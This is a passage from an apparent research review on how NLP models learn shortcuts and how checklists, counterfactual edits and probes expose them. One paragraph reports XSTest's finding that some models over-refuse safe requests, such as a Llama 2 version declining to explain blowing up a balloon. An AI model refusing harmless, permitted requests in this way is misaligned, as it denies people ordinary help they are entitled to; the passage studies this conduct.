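The second study was a controlled experiment. Eighteen people with some experience in language processing had two hours each to test BERT on duplicate questions. They worked in three equal groups, could all look at the benchmark's validation examples, and wrote only minimum functionality tests:

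| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounts for most of the improvement. It more than doubled the number of bugs people found. Templates added less than one bug per person, even though they produced about forty times as many examples per test. Without the list, people tested little beyond typos, vocabulary and synonyms. The groups were small and participants rated their own bugs, though an outsider's ratings were nearly the same.

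So a general list of what language involves was enough for participants to find serious failures in a model without studying its training data. They used the list only to choose what to test, and did not have to predict which tests the model would fail.

### HateCheck: asking people who see the failures

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to hate speech detection in *HateCheck* and documented where each test came from. They reviewed earlier research, including error analyses, and interviewed 21 people at 16 organizations that deal with online hate. They asked, among other things, what content the interviewees had seen moderation systems get wrong. The most common concern was counter speech, in which people quote a hateful statement to condemn it.

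This produced 59 ideas for tests. The researchers kept 29, dropping those that needed context and those without an agreed right answer, such as hateful jokes. Some of the 29 tests cover recognized kinds of hate, such as threats. Others are based on known failures. Earlier work had shown that these systems misclassify negated statements, so HateCheck includes "No Muslim deserves to die". Eighteen tests contain hateful statements and eleven contain similar statements that aren't hateful, with 3,728 examples in all.

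Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different set of labeled tweets, and two commercial systems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Right answer | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hateful use of slurs | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
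| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

They conclude that the models partly follow keyword rules, such as treating any slur as hateful. The evidence is strongest for SiftNinja, which flagged only 9% of all the hateful examples, but half of the hateful examples with slurs and 81.5% of the harmless examples with reclaimed slurs. The first BERT model appears to have learned about individual words instead of slurs in general, since it got every reclaimed use of three slurs for gay people wrong and every reclaimed use of a slur for women right.

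HateCheck comes closer to a shortcut test than most of CheckList because it pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that share their wording. But Röttger and colleagues say the tests offer only "indirect insights" into the causes of a model's errors. They suggest using Liu and colleagues' inoculation method to find out whether the training data or the architecture is responsible.

The two BERT models share an architecture but fail differently. On sentences that differ only in the group they mention, the first model got 34.9% right for women and 71.0% for disabled people, while the second got 52.3% and 37.1%. The training data probably explain much of the difference, although chance in training may also contribute, since the researchers tested only one copy of each model.

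### AdaTest: letting failures steer the search

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) automates much of the search for test ideas with a tool called AdaTest. The tool gives the language model GPT-3 a few existing tests on a topic and has it write many more. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the model under test and shows the user those that it fails or nearly fails. The user keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round.

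The search can start from tests the model passes. One user began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's sentiment system correctly gave a probability of 0 of being positive. That probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people without technical training looked for harmless political opinions that Perspective labeled toxic, and found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they typed examples themselves. These figures measure how productive a search is, not how often a model fails, because AdaTest is designed to find failures.

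It also exposed gaps in CheckList's results. Microsoft's system had failed only 4% of the cases in a CheckList test that included clearly positive sentences, and none in a test of negated positives. The experts still found many failures on these topics. For example, the system recognized "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral. A low failure rate on a template may therefore apply only to sentences built like the template.

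*Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) points out that finding a failure doesn't tell a developer how to fix it. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned models on the tests those models had failed, and often found that this created new shortcuts. After a sentiment model had learned to label "I am an undocumented new hire" as neutral, it also labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral.

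Shortcuts can be hard to foresee even with full knowledge of the added training data. In another case, the data taught a model that becoming "more patient" and becoming "less irritable" are the same thing. CheckList's designers included pairs in the reverse order, apparently because they expected a model to learn that "more" must come first. The model instead learned to accept "more" with the opposite quality, and even unrelated pairs such as "more British" and "less American". AdaTest found these errors only by testing the retrained model.

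Held-out accuracy barely revealed such side effects. Training on CheckList examples for six topics lowered a duplicate-question model's held-out accuracy from 91.9% to 91.0%, but its accuracy on PAWS, a set of pairs that share most of their words, fell from 44.4% to 32.9%. With several rounds of AdaTest instead, PAWS accuracy rose to 53.8%.

### Checklists for large language models

Metamorphic tests, a term from software engineering, compare answers to related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 rules for such tests from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models failed 18% of about 560,000 tests. But when the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were genuine. If that share holds in general, the real failure rate was closer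 to 11%. Many false alarms came from edits that were meant to preserve a text's meaning but changed it.

A genuine failure is also hard to trace to its cause. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which discusses the same study, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failed test points to a particular piece of code. In a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters trained on data that the tester never saw.

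*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) adapts CheckList's capabilities to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 questions or messages per task. On yes-or-no questions without background information, pass rates were lowest for negation, at 60% to 68%. Some test items are doubtful. The paper's rule is that negation should reverse the answer, but one item changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same. Another changes "every Chief Justice of the United States" to "every female Chief Justice". GPT-4o's answer changed, which the researchers describe as possible bias, but the two questions aren't equivalent because no woman had held that office.

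Better-controlled tests also find problems with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time. When the models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

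Yoon and colleagues found that in four open models, negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative. The researchers needed experiments on the models' internal activity to establish this. The models fail when negation weakens the original answer too little, which helps explain why they repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. The failure therefore looks like neither a missing skill nor a shortcut that ignores "not".

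Some checklists for language models target a shortcut. *XSTest* (2023) tests whether models refuse too much by giving them safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. One version of Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react too strongly to certain words. This explanation assumes that the models don't simply refuse everything.

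Newer models do considerably better on HateCheck. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 still misjudged 77% to 94% of the counter speech that quotes hate. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four newer models from Chinese companies. All had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless examples) above 95%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash misjudged 27 of the 173 examples of counter speech that quotes hate, or 16%.

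An old failure, detecting hate against some groups less reliably than others, remained in a milder form. Wang and Song compared sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and found that Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. The models' explanations also varied by group. For example, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

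Only the group changes between these sentences, so the models can't simply lack the ability to recognize hate in them. The comparison doesn't show where the difference comes from, and the models' explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't significantly narrow the gap.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. All four models gave the "wrong" answer on 26 examples, compared with about three expected if their mistakes were independent. In 24 of the 26, the models flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck counts as harmless because it doesn't target a protected group.

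## Can counterfactual edits expose a shortcut that nobody has named?

Counterfactually augmented data require neither the suspected rules that HANS started from nor a list of skills like CheckList's. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit texts just enough to change the correct label. If the editors leave everything else alone, any cue that has no bearing on the label stays in the text. A model that relies on such a cue will get the edited text wrong, even if nobody has thought of that cue.

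### What makes a cue spurious

Ordinary statistical learning doesn't distinguish relevant features from those that merely correlate with the label. If "excellent" and "romantic" both predict positive film reviews, training rewards a classifier for using either word. Kaushik and colleagues use causality to draw the distinction. They call an association spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from a causal path between the feature and the label. Suppose horror films tend to have small budgets, and small budgets tend to produce bad films. "Horror" would then predict bad reviews, but replacing the word in a review wouldn't change the reviewer's opinion.

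In practice, this means asking what would happen to the label if only that feature changed. No program could answer this for raw text, so the researchers left it to people.

### What the editors did

Mechanical Turk workers had to edit IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The final dataset has 2,440 reviews, each with one edited version.

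For NLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair, leaving the other sentence unchanged, to produce each of the two labels that the pair didn't have. Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" (entailment) to "Students are on the soccer field" (contradiction). Three other workers then checked each new pair. This gave 9,064 edited pairs from 2,266 originals, and the two datasets together cost about $10,800.

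The two people who edited each review often changed different words. Their changes overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by only 16.2% for the longest reviews. A review usually contains many reasons for its verdict, so an editor can reverse the verdict in many ways, and may leave a word unchanged only because they didn't need to change it.

### How models did on the edited texts

The table shows accuracy on original and edited reviews for BERT and a Bi-LSTM, a smaller network that reads text in both directions:

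| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets (3,414) | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The Bi-LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original reviews to 55.7% on the edited ones, which is close to chance. A model that ignored the edits would give both versions of a review the same answer, so it would score only 20.7% on the edited ones. The two scores imply that the Bi-LSTM got both versions right for at least 35% of the reviews. It evidently used some of the words that the editors changed, along with much that they didn't. BERT's accuracy fell by only about 5 points.

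Some of these errors may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Several editors put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic, and a small network might not detect the sarcasm. The edited reviews also have a recognizable style, since BERT could learn to distinguish them from the originals with 77.3% accuracy.

BERT did much worse on NLI, especially when the editors had changed the premise:

| BERT's training pairs | Original SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypothesis sentences |
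|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| All of SNLI | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Adding the edited pairs raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points compared with adding the same number of original pairs, but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI by 4 points.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained a Bi-LSTM on the hypothesis sentences alone. With all of SNLI, it scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the pairs with edited premises. The second number follows almost entirely from the design. Each hypothesis sentence now appears with two new premises, which call for the two labels that the original pair didn't have. A model that can't see the premise gives all three pairs the same label. If it was right about the original, it is wrong about both edited pairs, and otherwise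 it is right about exactly one of them:

(100% − 69.0%) / 2 = 15.5%

By the same calculation, the BERT trained on 1,666 pairs would have scored about 14% on edited premises if it had ignored the premise. It scored 39.7%, so it was using the premise, though not well enough.

When the researchers retrained the premise-blind model on the combined data, it got only 44.0% of the original pairs right. This shows that the edits removed much of the information in the hypothesis sentences, but not what a model that sees both sentences will rely on instead.

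### Film genre

The premise edits tested a shortcut that already had a name. Kaushik and colleagues cite Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues on cues in SNLI's hypothesis sentences, and the design of the edits makes those cues useless.

The film reviews are a better example of discovery. The researchers trained a linear classifier on word counts and looked at the words with the largest weights. "Romantic" was among the strongest signs of a positive review and "horror" among the strongest signs of a negative one. The list also included "script", "minutes" and "my". In the combined data, a review that mentions horror appears once with each label, and these words lost most of their weight when the classifier was trained on that data.

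The edits were only partly responsible for finding the genre cue. Anyone could have seen both "horror" and "awful" in the weights of a classifier trained on the original reviews, but the weights don't show which word is a shortcut. The edits helped to tell them apart, because editors changed words like "awful" and left "horror" alone.

This sorting is imperfect, because Kaushik and colleagues write that the editors never changed the irrelevant words, yet one word on their list, "even", is also among the words the editors most often added and removed. They also don't measure how much of the Bi-LSTM's fall came from genre. The edited reviews showed that the network was relying on something other than the words the editors changed, but Kaushik and colleagues needed a simpler model with readable weights to infer what that might be.

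### Contrast sets: edits by experts

Edited examples can also be used only for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew each of ten datasets well, usually the dataset's creators, to edit some of its test examples. The few edited versions of an example form a contrast set, and most of them have a different correct answer from the original.

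The experts first list the abilities that the dataset should test, then write edits for each. They don't look at a model's answers while editing, because doing so would tailor the test to that model's mistakes. Gardner and colleagues do allow a quick trial with a model beforehand to see which abilities are worth the effort, so observed failures can still influence which abilities are tested.

For DROP, which has questions that require counting and arithmetic, the experts also used what they knew about the question writers. Questions about the order of events usually mentioned the events in the same order as the passage, so they changed the order.

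The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. These are five of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is the review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
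| DROP | Counting and arithmetic questions | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in DROP's first two columns, which give F1. Consistency isn't comparable across datasets, partly because getting three versions right is harder than getting two right. In the four datasets where the researchers checked, people scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

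The parsing result comes closest to exposing an unnamed shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the parser's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would have got both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3% of the time, so it must often have attached the phrase to the same word in both versions. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser defaults to one attachment for each combination of words such as "demanded talks with", largely regardless of what follows. They had chosen this kind of ambiguity in advance, but they inferred the rule from the parser's answers.

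A good score is much less informative. The experts can write only a few of the possible edits, so a model that passes may still rely on a shortcut that none of their edits affected.

### Do edited examples make better training data?

Kaushik and colleagues hoped that models trained on edited reviews would also do better on other kinds of text. They trained five models on either a mix of 3,400 original and edited reviews or 3,400 original reviews, then tested them on text from Amazon, Yelp and Twitter. Models trained on the mix did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The Bi-LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 65.9% to 82.7%, and BERT's from 80.0% to 85.1%.

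The results were different for NLI. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs and tested it on MNLI. It did better than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, so the edits helped no more than ordinary new examples would have.

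Huang and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety may explain this. The edited dataset has 42,500 different four-word sequences, while ordinary SNLI samples of the same size have about 60,200. An edited sentence repeats most of its original, so it adds less new text. They think an edit probably takes as long as writing a new example, in which case there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

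### What happens when editors change only some of the reasons

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point to a more basic problem, which is that an edited pair teaches a model only about the feature the editor changed. For example, a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Only the verb differs between the versions, so they teach a model to look at verbs. Changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed the label, but the model learns nothing about numbers from this pair.

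They make the argument precise with a small mathematical model. The label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. Each example has valid features *x*ᵣ, whose relation to the label always holds, and spurious features *x*ₛ, whose relation to the label may change in new data:

*x*ᵣ = *y*μᵣ + noise  *x*ₛ = *y*μₛ + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with variance 1. A linear model fitted to these data uses both kinds of feature, because both predict the label.

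A complete edit reverses the label and subtracts 2*y*μᵣ from the valid features, which moves them to the other label's average. It leaves the spurious features unchanged, so they occur equally often with each label in the combined original and edited data, and the fitted model gives them no weight. Kaushik and colleagues wanted this result, and the editors didn't need to know what the spurious features were to produce it.

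Suppose there are two groups of valid features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the editors change only *x*₁. Then *x*₂, like a spurious feature, stays the same when the label reverses, so the model gives it no weight. Nothing in the combined data distinguishes a valid feature that nobody edited from a spurious one.

Whether this does more harm than good depends on how much of the valid signal the editors changed. If μᵣ and μₛ both have length 1, that share is *a* = ‖μ₁‖², where μ₁ is the part of μᵣ that belongs to *x*₁. The table gives each fitted model's weights, and its average squared distance from the ideal model's output on new data where the spurious features carry no information:

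| Training data | Weight on *x*₁ | Weight on *x*₂ | Weight on *x*ₛ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | μ₁/3 | μ₂/3 | μₛ/3 | 1/6 |
| With complete edits | μ₁/2 | μ₂/2 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits to *x*₁ only | μ₁/(1 + *a*) | 0 | 0 | 1/(1 + *a*) − 1/2 |

Incomplete edits are worse than none when the last error exceeds 1/6, which happens if *a* is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, (1 + √13)/6 or about 0.767, but their stated assumptions seem to lead to 1/2. Under either threshold, changing only a small part of what matters can make a model worse than it would be without edits.

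### Testing the argument on real edits

Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, and the baseline had 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
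| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved performance on the same type of edit and hurt it on the other types shown, as expected from the argument. Training on phrase replacements worked better, probably because they include many kinds of change.

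Results on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, fit the mathematical model less well. Training with word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested, including number changes (from 61.0% to 70.8%). But the mathematical model assumes that every example has an edited version, and only 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edited versions. The neural model could still use the original questions to learn features that nobody had edited.

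Training on edited SNLI pairs gives better results on MNLI than training on unedited pairs only when the training set has fewer than about 2,000 examples. A larger sample of ordinary pairs covers more of the valid features, while the editors may keep making the same kinds of change.

Edits can even strengthen a known shortcut. Among SNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis sentence, the share of contradictions was higher after editing than before. On MNLI pairs that have such a negation but aren't contradictions, training on edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang and colleagues had also found lower accuracy on the negation stress test, but the MNLI pairs are better evidence because they are ordinary sentences, while the stress test also changes word overlap.

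Word overlap has the same problem for a simpler reason. An editor who turns an entailment into a contradiction usually adds a word that the premise lacks, such as "drinking", which lowers the overlap as well as changing the label. Joshi and He found that the edited data had a stronger link between high overlap and entailment, and their models got less than 10% of the HANS conflict cases right whether or not the training data included edits. Editors told to leave irrelevant things alone can keep a word like "horror" in place, but overlap is a relation between two sentences, so changing either sentence tends to change it.

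### When the method should work

A later paper by Kaushik's group, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offers an account of why edits help. In its simplest version, a hidden common cause *z* affects two features, but only one of them affects the label:

*x*₁ = *bz* + noise  *x*₂ = *cz* + noise  *y* = *kx*₁ + noise

A linear model that is given *x*₁ exactly puts no weight on *x*₂, because *x*₂ adds no information. If the model is given only a noisy version of *x*₁, *x*₂ becomes useful because it helps predict *z*, and therefore *x*₁. The more noise there is, the more the model relies on *x*₂. The researchers argue that a network's imperfect processing of language has a similar effect to this noise. Edits help because they change *x*₁ independently of *z*, so *x*₂ no longer helps predict *x*₁.

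If the edited words are like *x*₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should hurt accuracy most on new kinds of text, while scrambling the other words should do less harm there. For a linear classifier trained on film reviews, scrambling all the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Scrambling all the others lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell in both cases, by 31.4 points when the edited words were scrambled and 13.6 when the others were. Words chosen by automatic methods, such as a network's attention scores, didn't show the same pattern, so the human edits seem to carry information that those methods miss.

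The account has only one causal feature, so the problem of incomplete edits can't arise in it. It explains how edits neutralize a cue, while Joshi and He explain what else the edits may neutralize. The experiments don't conflict much either, because they involve different tasks. Kaushik's group found gains on outside data in sentiment analysis, and Huang and colleagues found none in NLI. An editor has to change many phrases to reverse a long review but often just one word to change an NLI label, which may be why the review edits cover more of the features that determine the label.

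The gains in sentiment analysis also depend on the new data. Kaushik and colleagues point out that a link between genre and opinion learned from book reviews probably won't help with kitchen appliances, but might still hold for audiobooks. If it does, a model that had stopped using genre would lose a useful clue.

### Edits written by language models

Language models let researchers produce thousands of edits aimed at particular cues with much less work. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first used counts to find two-word phrases in SNLI's hypothesis sentences that went with one label. "Nobody is", for example, occurred only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then edited the premises of pairs containing these phrases to change the label.

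A small model, ELECTRA, got both versions right in 63.5% of cases, and in 81.0% after further training on similar edits. That training lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%, though mixing in fresh samples of the original data limited the loss to one percentage point. These edits can't reveal much that is new, because the cues had already been identified by counting in the training data. The same process produced the training and test edits, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of edits.

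Without such a target, model-written edits are less reliable on NLI. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked three language models for edits that would change a classifier's answer. The English edits succeeded 87% to 92% of the time on topic classification, but only 43% to 51% of the time on NLI. They also found that flaws in the edits limited their benefit as training data.

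If an edit doesn't change the classifier's answer, either the language model didn't change the meaning enough, or it did and the classifier ignored the change because it was relying on a shortcut. Kaushik's edits were meant to reveal the second case, but a success rate based on the classifier's answers counts both as bad edits.

Methods that keep editing until the answer changes could make this worse. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gave language models feedback from the classifier, including which words had influenced it most. On SNLI, success rates rose from 17–53% for single attempts to as much as 83%, and adding the resulting edits to the training data improved accuracy. But if a classifier treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, the quickest way to change its answer may be to add "nobody", whatever the correct label is. Such an edit can reveal a shortcut, but only if someone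 checks whether the correct label changed too.

Ravuru and Srivastava address the naming problem more directly. In their method, described earlier, the language model that proposes surface patterns doesn't see the labels. On a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, six of the ten patterns it selected contained words for groups such as religions or races. These six covered six of the eight groups whose names the dataset's creators track as possible sources of bias. A simple count of the words most associated with toxicity yielded only insults.

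Another of the ten patterns was derogatory language, which is hard to call a spurious sign of toxicity, so someone still has to decide which patterns are legitimate reasons for a label. The method also requires each pattern to be a short program that returns true or false for a text, so it can't find a shortcut that depends on meaning, topic or style.

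## Can training data reveal in advance which heuristic a model will learn?

Overlap, negation and sentence length all predict labels in MNLI, but counting how often each occurs with each label doesn't show which of them BERT will use. A model learns only some of the predictive cues in its training set. To find out what determines which cues a model learns, researchers build training sets in which they know every cue, then test the trained model for each one.

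### Equally useful cues, unequal use

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, trained image networks on pictures with two features that predicted the label equally well. According to a summary in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), the networks typically favored the feature that a linear classifier could detect best in the untrained network's activations. In some cases, they relied on a less predictive feature with a linear relation to the label over a more predictive one with a more complicated relation.

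Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found a similar pattern with more cues. Networks learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial marks, such as a colored border or a small patch in a corner. Each mark agreed with the label in 95% of the training pictures, so a count of agreements would have ranked all eight equally. But in the three training runs that Alavi checked, the network used six of the marks every time, a checkerboard texture twice, and the faintest mark, a pattern of barely visible stripes, clearly only once.

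Alavi also analyzes a simple linear model that shows when such counts are enough. Each cue has a strength, and the model answers correctly if the cues pointing to the right answer have a larger total strength than those pointing to the wrong one. If every cue is sometimes wrong and there is unlimited data, the strength depends only on ρ, the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label:

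strength = log [ ρ / (1 − ρ) ]

But if the cues are never wrong in training, long training leads to a different result:

strength = *b*²

Here *b* is the size of the cue in the input, such as the brightness of a mark. Without counterexamples in the training data, the cues predict the labels equally well, so the model gives more weight to the more prominent one. The valid feature is also weighted by its prominence, even though it is always right.

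The formula also shows how a diagnostic test can miss shortcuts. Suppose the valid feature has strength 1 and two shortcuts have strength 0.8 each. If one shortcut points to the wrong answer, the model still answers correctly, because the right answer has a total strength of 1.8 against 0.8. If both do, it answers wrongly, because 1.6 is greater than 1. A test that reverses one shortcut at a time and looks only for changed answers would therefore find neither. This happened with the eight marks. A search for changed answers found no shortcut in three of five runs, although the networks got every picture wrong when all eight marks were misleading. A search that measured changes in the networks' confidence found all eight marks in every run.

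### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two measurements predict whether a fine-tuned language model will use a shortcut. Their training examples vary in a target feature *t*, which determines the label, and a spurious feature *s*, which usually occurs with *t*.

The evidence against the shortcut is the share of training examples that have *s* without *t*:

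*p* = (examples with *s* only) / (all examples)

If *p* is zero and *t* never occurs alone either, the features always appear together, and the data can't show which one matters.

Extractability is how easily the model can detect a feature after pretraining but before fine-tuning. The researchers measure it by training a probe to detect the feature in the model's activations. They then compute the minimum description length (MDL), roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the correct answers to someone who has the inputs.

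One way to compute the MDL is to give the probe the answers in batches. Before seeing each batch, the probe predicts its answers from what it has learned so far. Each answer adds −log₂ *q* bits to the MDL, where *q* is the probability the probe gave that answer. A 50% guess adds 1 bit, while a correct prediction made with 99% confidence adds about 0.01. A feature the probe picks up after a few examples therefore has a small MDL. The probe's final accuracy would be less informative, since a probe with enough examples may detect both the target and the shortcut almost perfectly. The relative extractability of the target is MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*), which is above 1 if the target is easier to detect than the shortcut.

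In experiments on artificial and natural language, both measurements correlated with the features that the fine-tuned models used. Models tended to rely on the more extractable feature, even when it predicted the label less well. These correlations help researchers rank shortcuts by how likely a model is to adopt them, but researchers can't use them to predict how often the model will fail. A researcher also has to name both features before training a probe to detect them, so the method can only compare features the researcher already suspects.

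The evidence measure is hard to apply to a real dataset because the result depends on which examples are included in the total. The 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic make up 0.07% of the training set, but 11% of the pairs with complete overlap. In the artificial datasets, about half of the examples contain the spurious feature, so the two percentages are much closer. A threshold from such an experiment therefore can't be applied directly to MNLI.

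The timing of the probe matters too. Joshi and colleagues measured extractability after training, in small networks trained on artificial data. It stayed high for cues that can affect the correct label without determining it, even when the cue and the label were statistically independent. They count lexical overlap among these cues, so finding it in the activations of a trained NLI model is weak evidence that the model uses it as a shortcut. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) adds that extractability is difficult to apply to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without fine-tuning.

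### The same test under reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to generate text that earns a higher reward. They had GPT-2, a small language model, continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10, and the model earned reward for positive text if the rating was above 6 and for negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

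When the two features always occurred together in training, the researchers tested the model on prompts with only one of them. The model's average reward was higher in tasks where the target feature was easier to extract, as Lovering and colleagues' account predicts.

They then added training prompts that contained only the spurious feature. With the most extractable targets, the model did well on such prompts without having seen any in training. In three harder tasks, it did well only when they made up 1%, 5% (the ratings task) and 50% (a task that involved counting white space) of the training prompts.

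Models that learned to ignore the shortcut didn't always learn the target feature. The training data never included prompts with only the target feature, and in most tasks, more evidence against the shortcut didn't reliably improve performance on those prompts. In the white-space task, a large amount of this evidence even lowered the reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to always write negative text, since few training prompts still called for anything else.

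The results support the account, but in a narrow setting. Each task had only one spurious feature, and the researchers excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. They consider this exclusion normal practice, since developers rarely keep a model that training has failed to improve, but it means the results describe only successful training runs.

### What pretraining changes

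Extractability depends on what a model has already learned, so pretraining should change which shortcuts it adopts. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), using twenty tasks whose training data fit two rules equally well. One rule depended on grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other on a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The two rules gave different labels on the test examples.

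The researchers pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. The models could represent the grammatical features after relatively little pretraining, but they needed far more before they relied on those features over surface features. Only the public version used the grammatical rule with some regularity. A model may therefore rely on a shortcut even when it can represent the features needed to avoid it.

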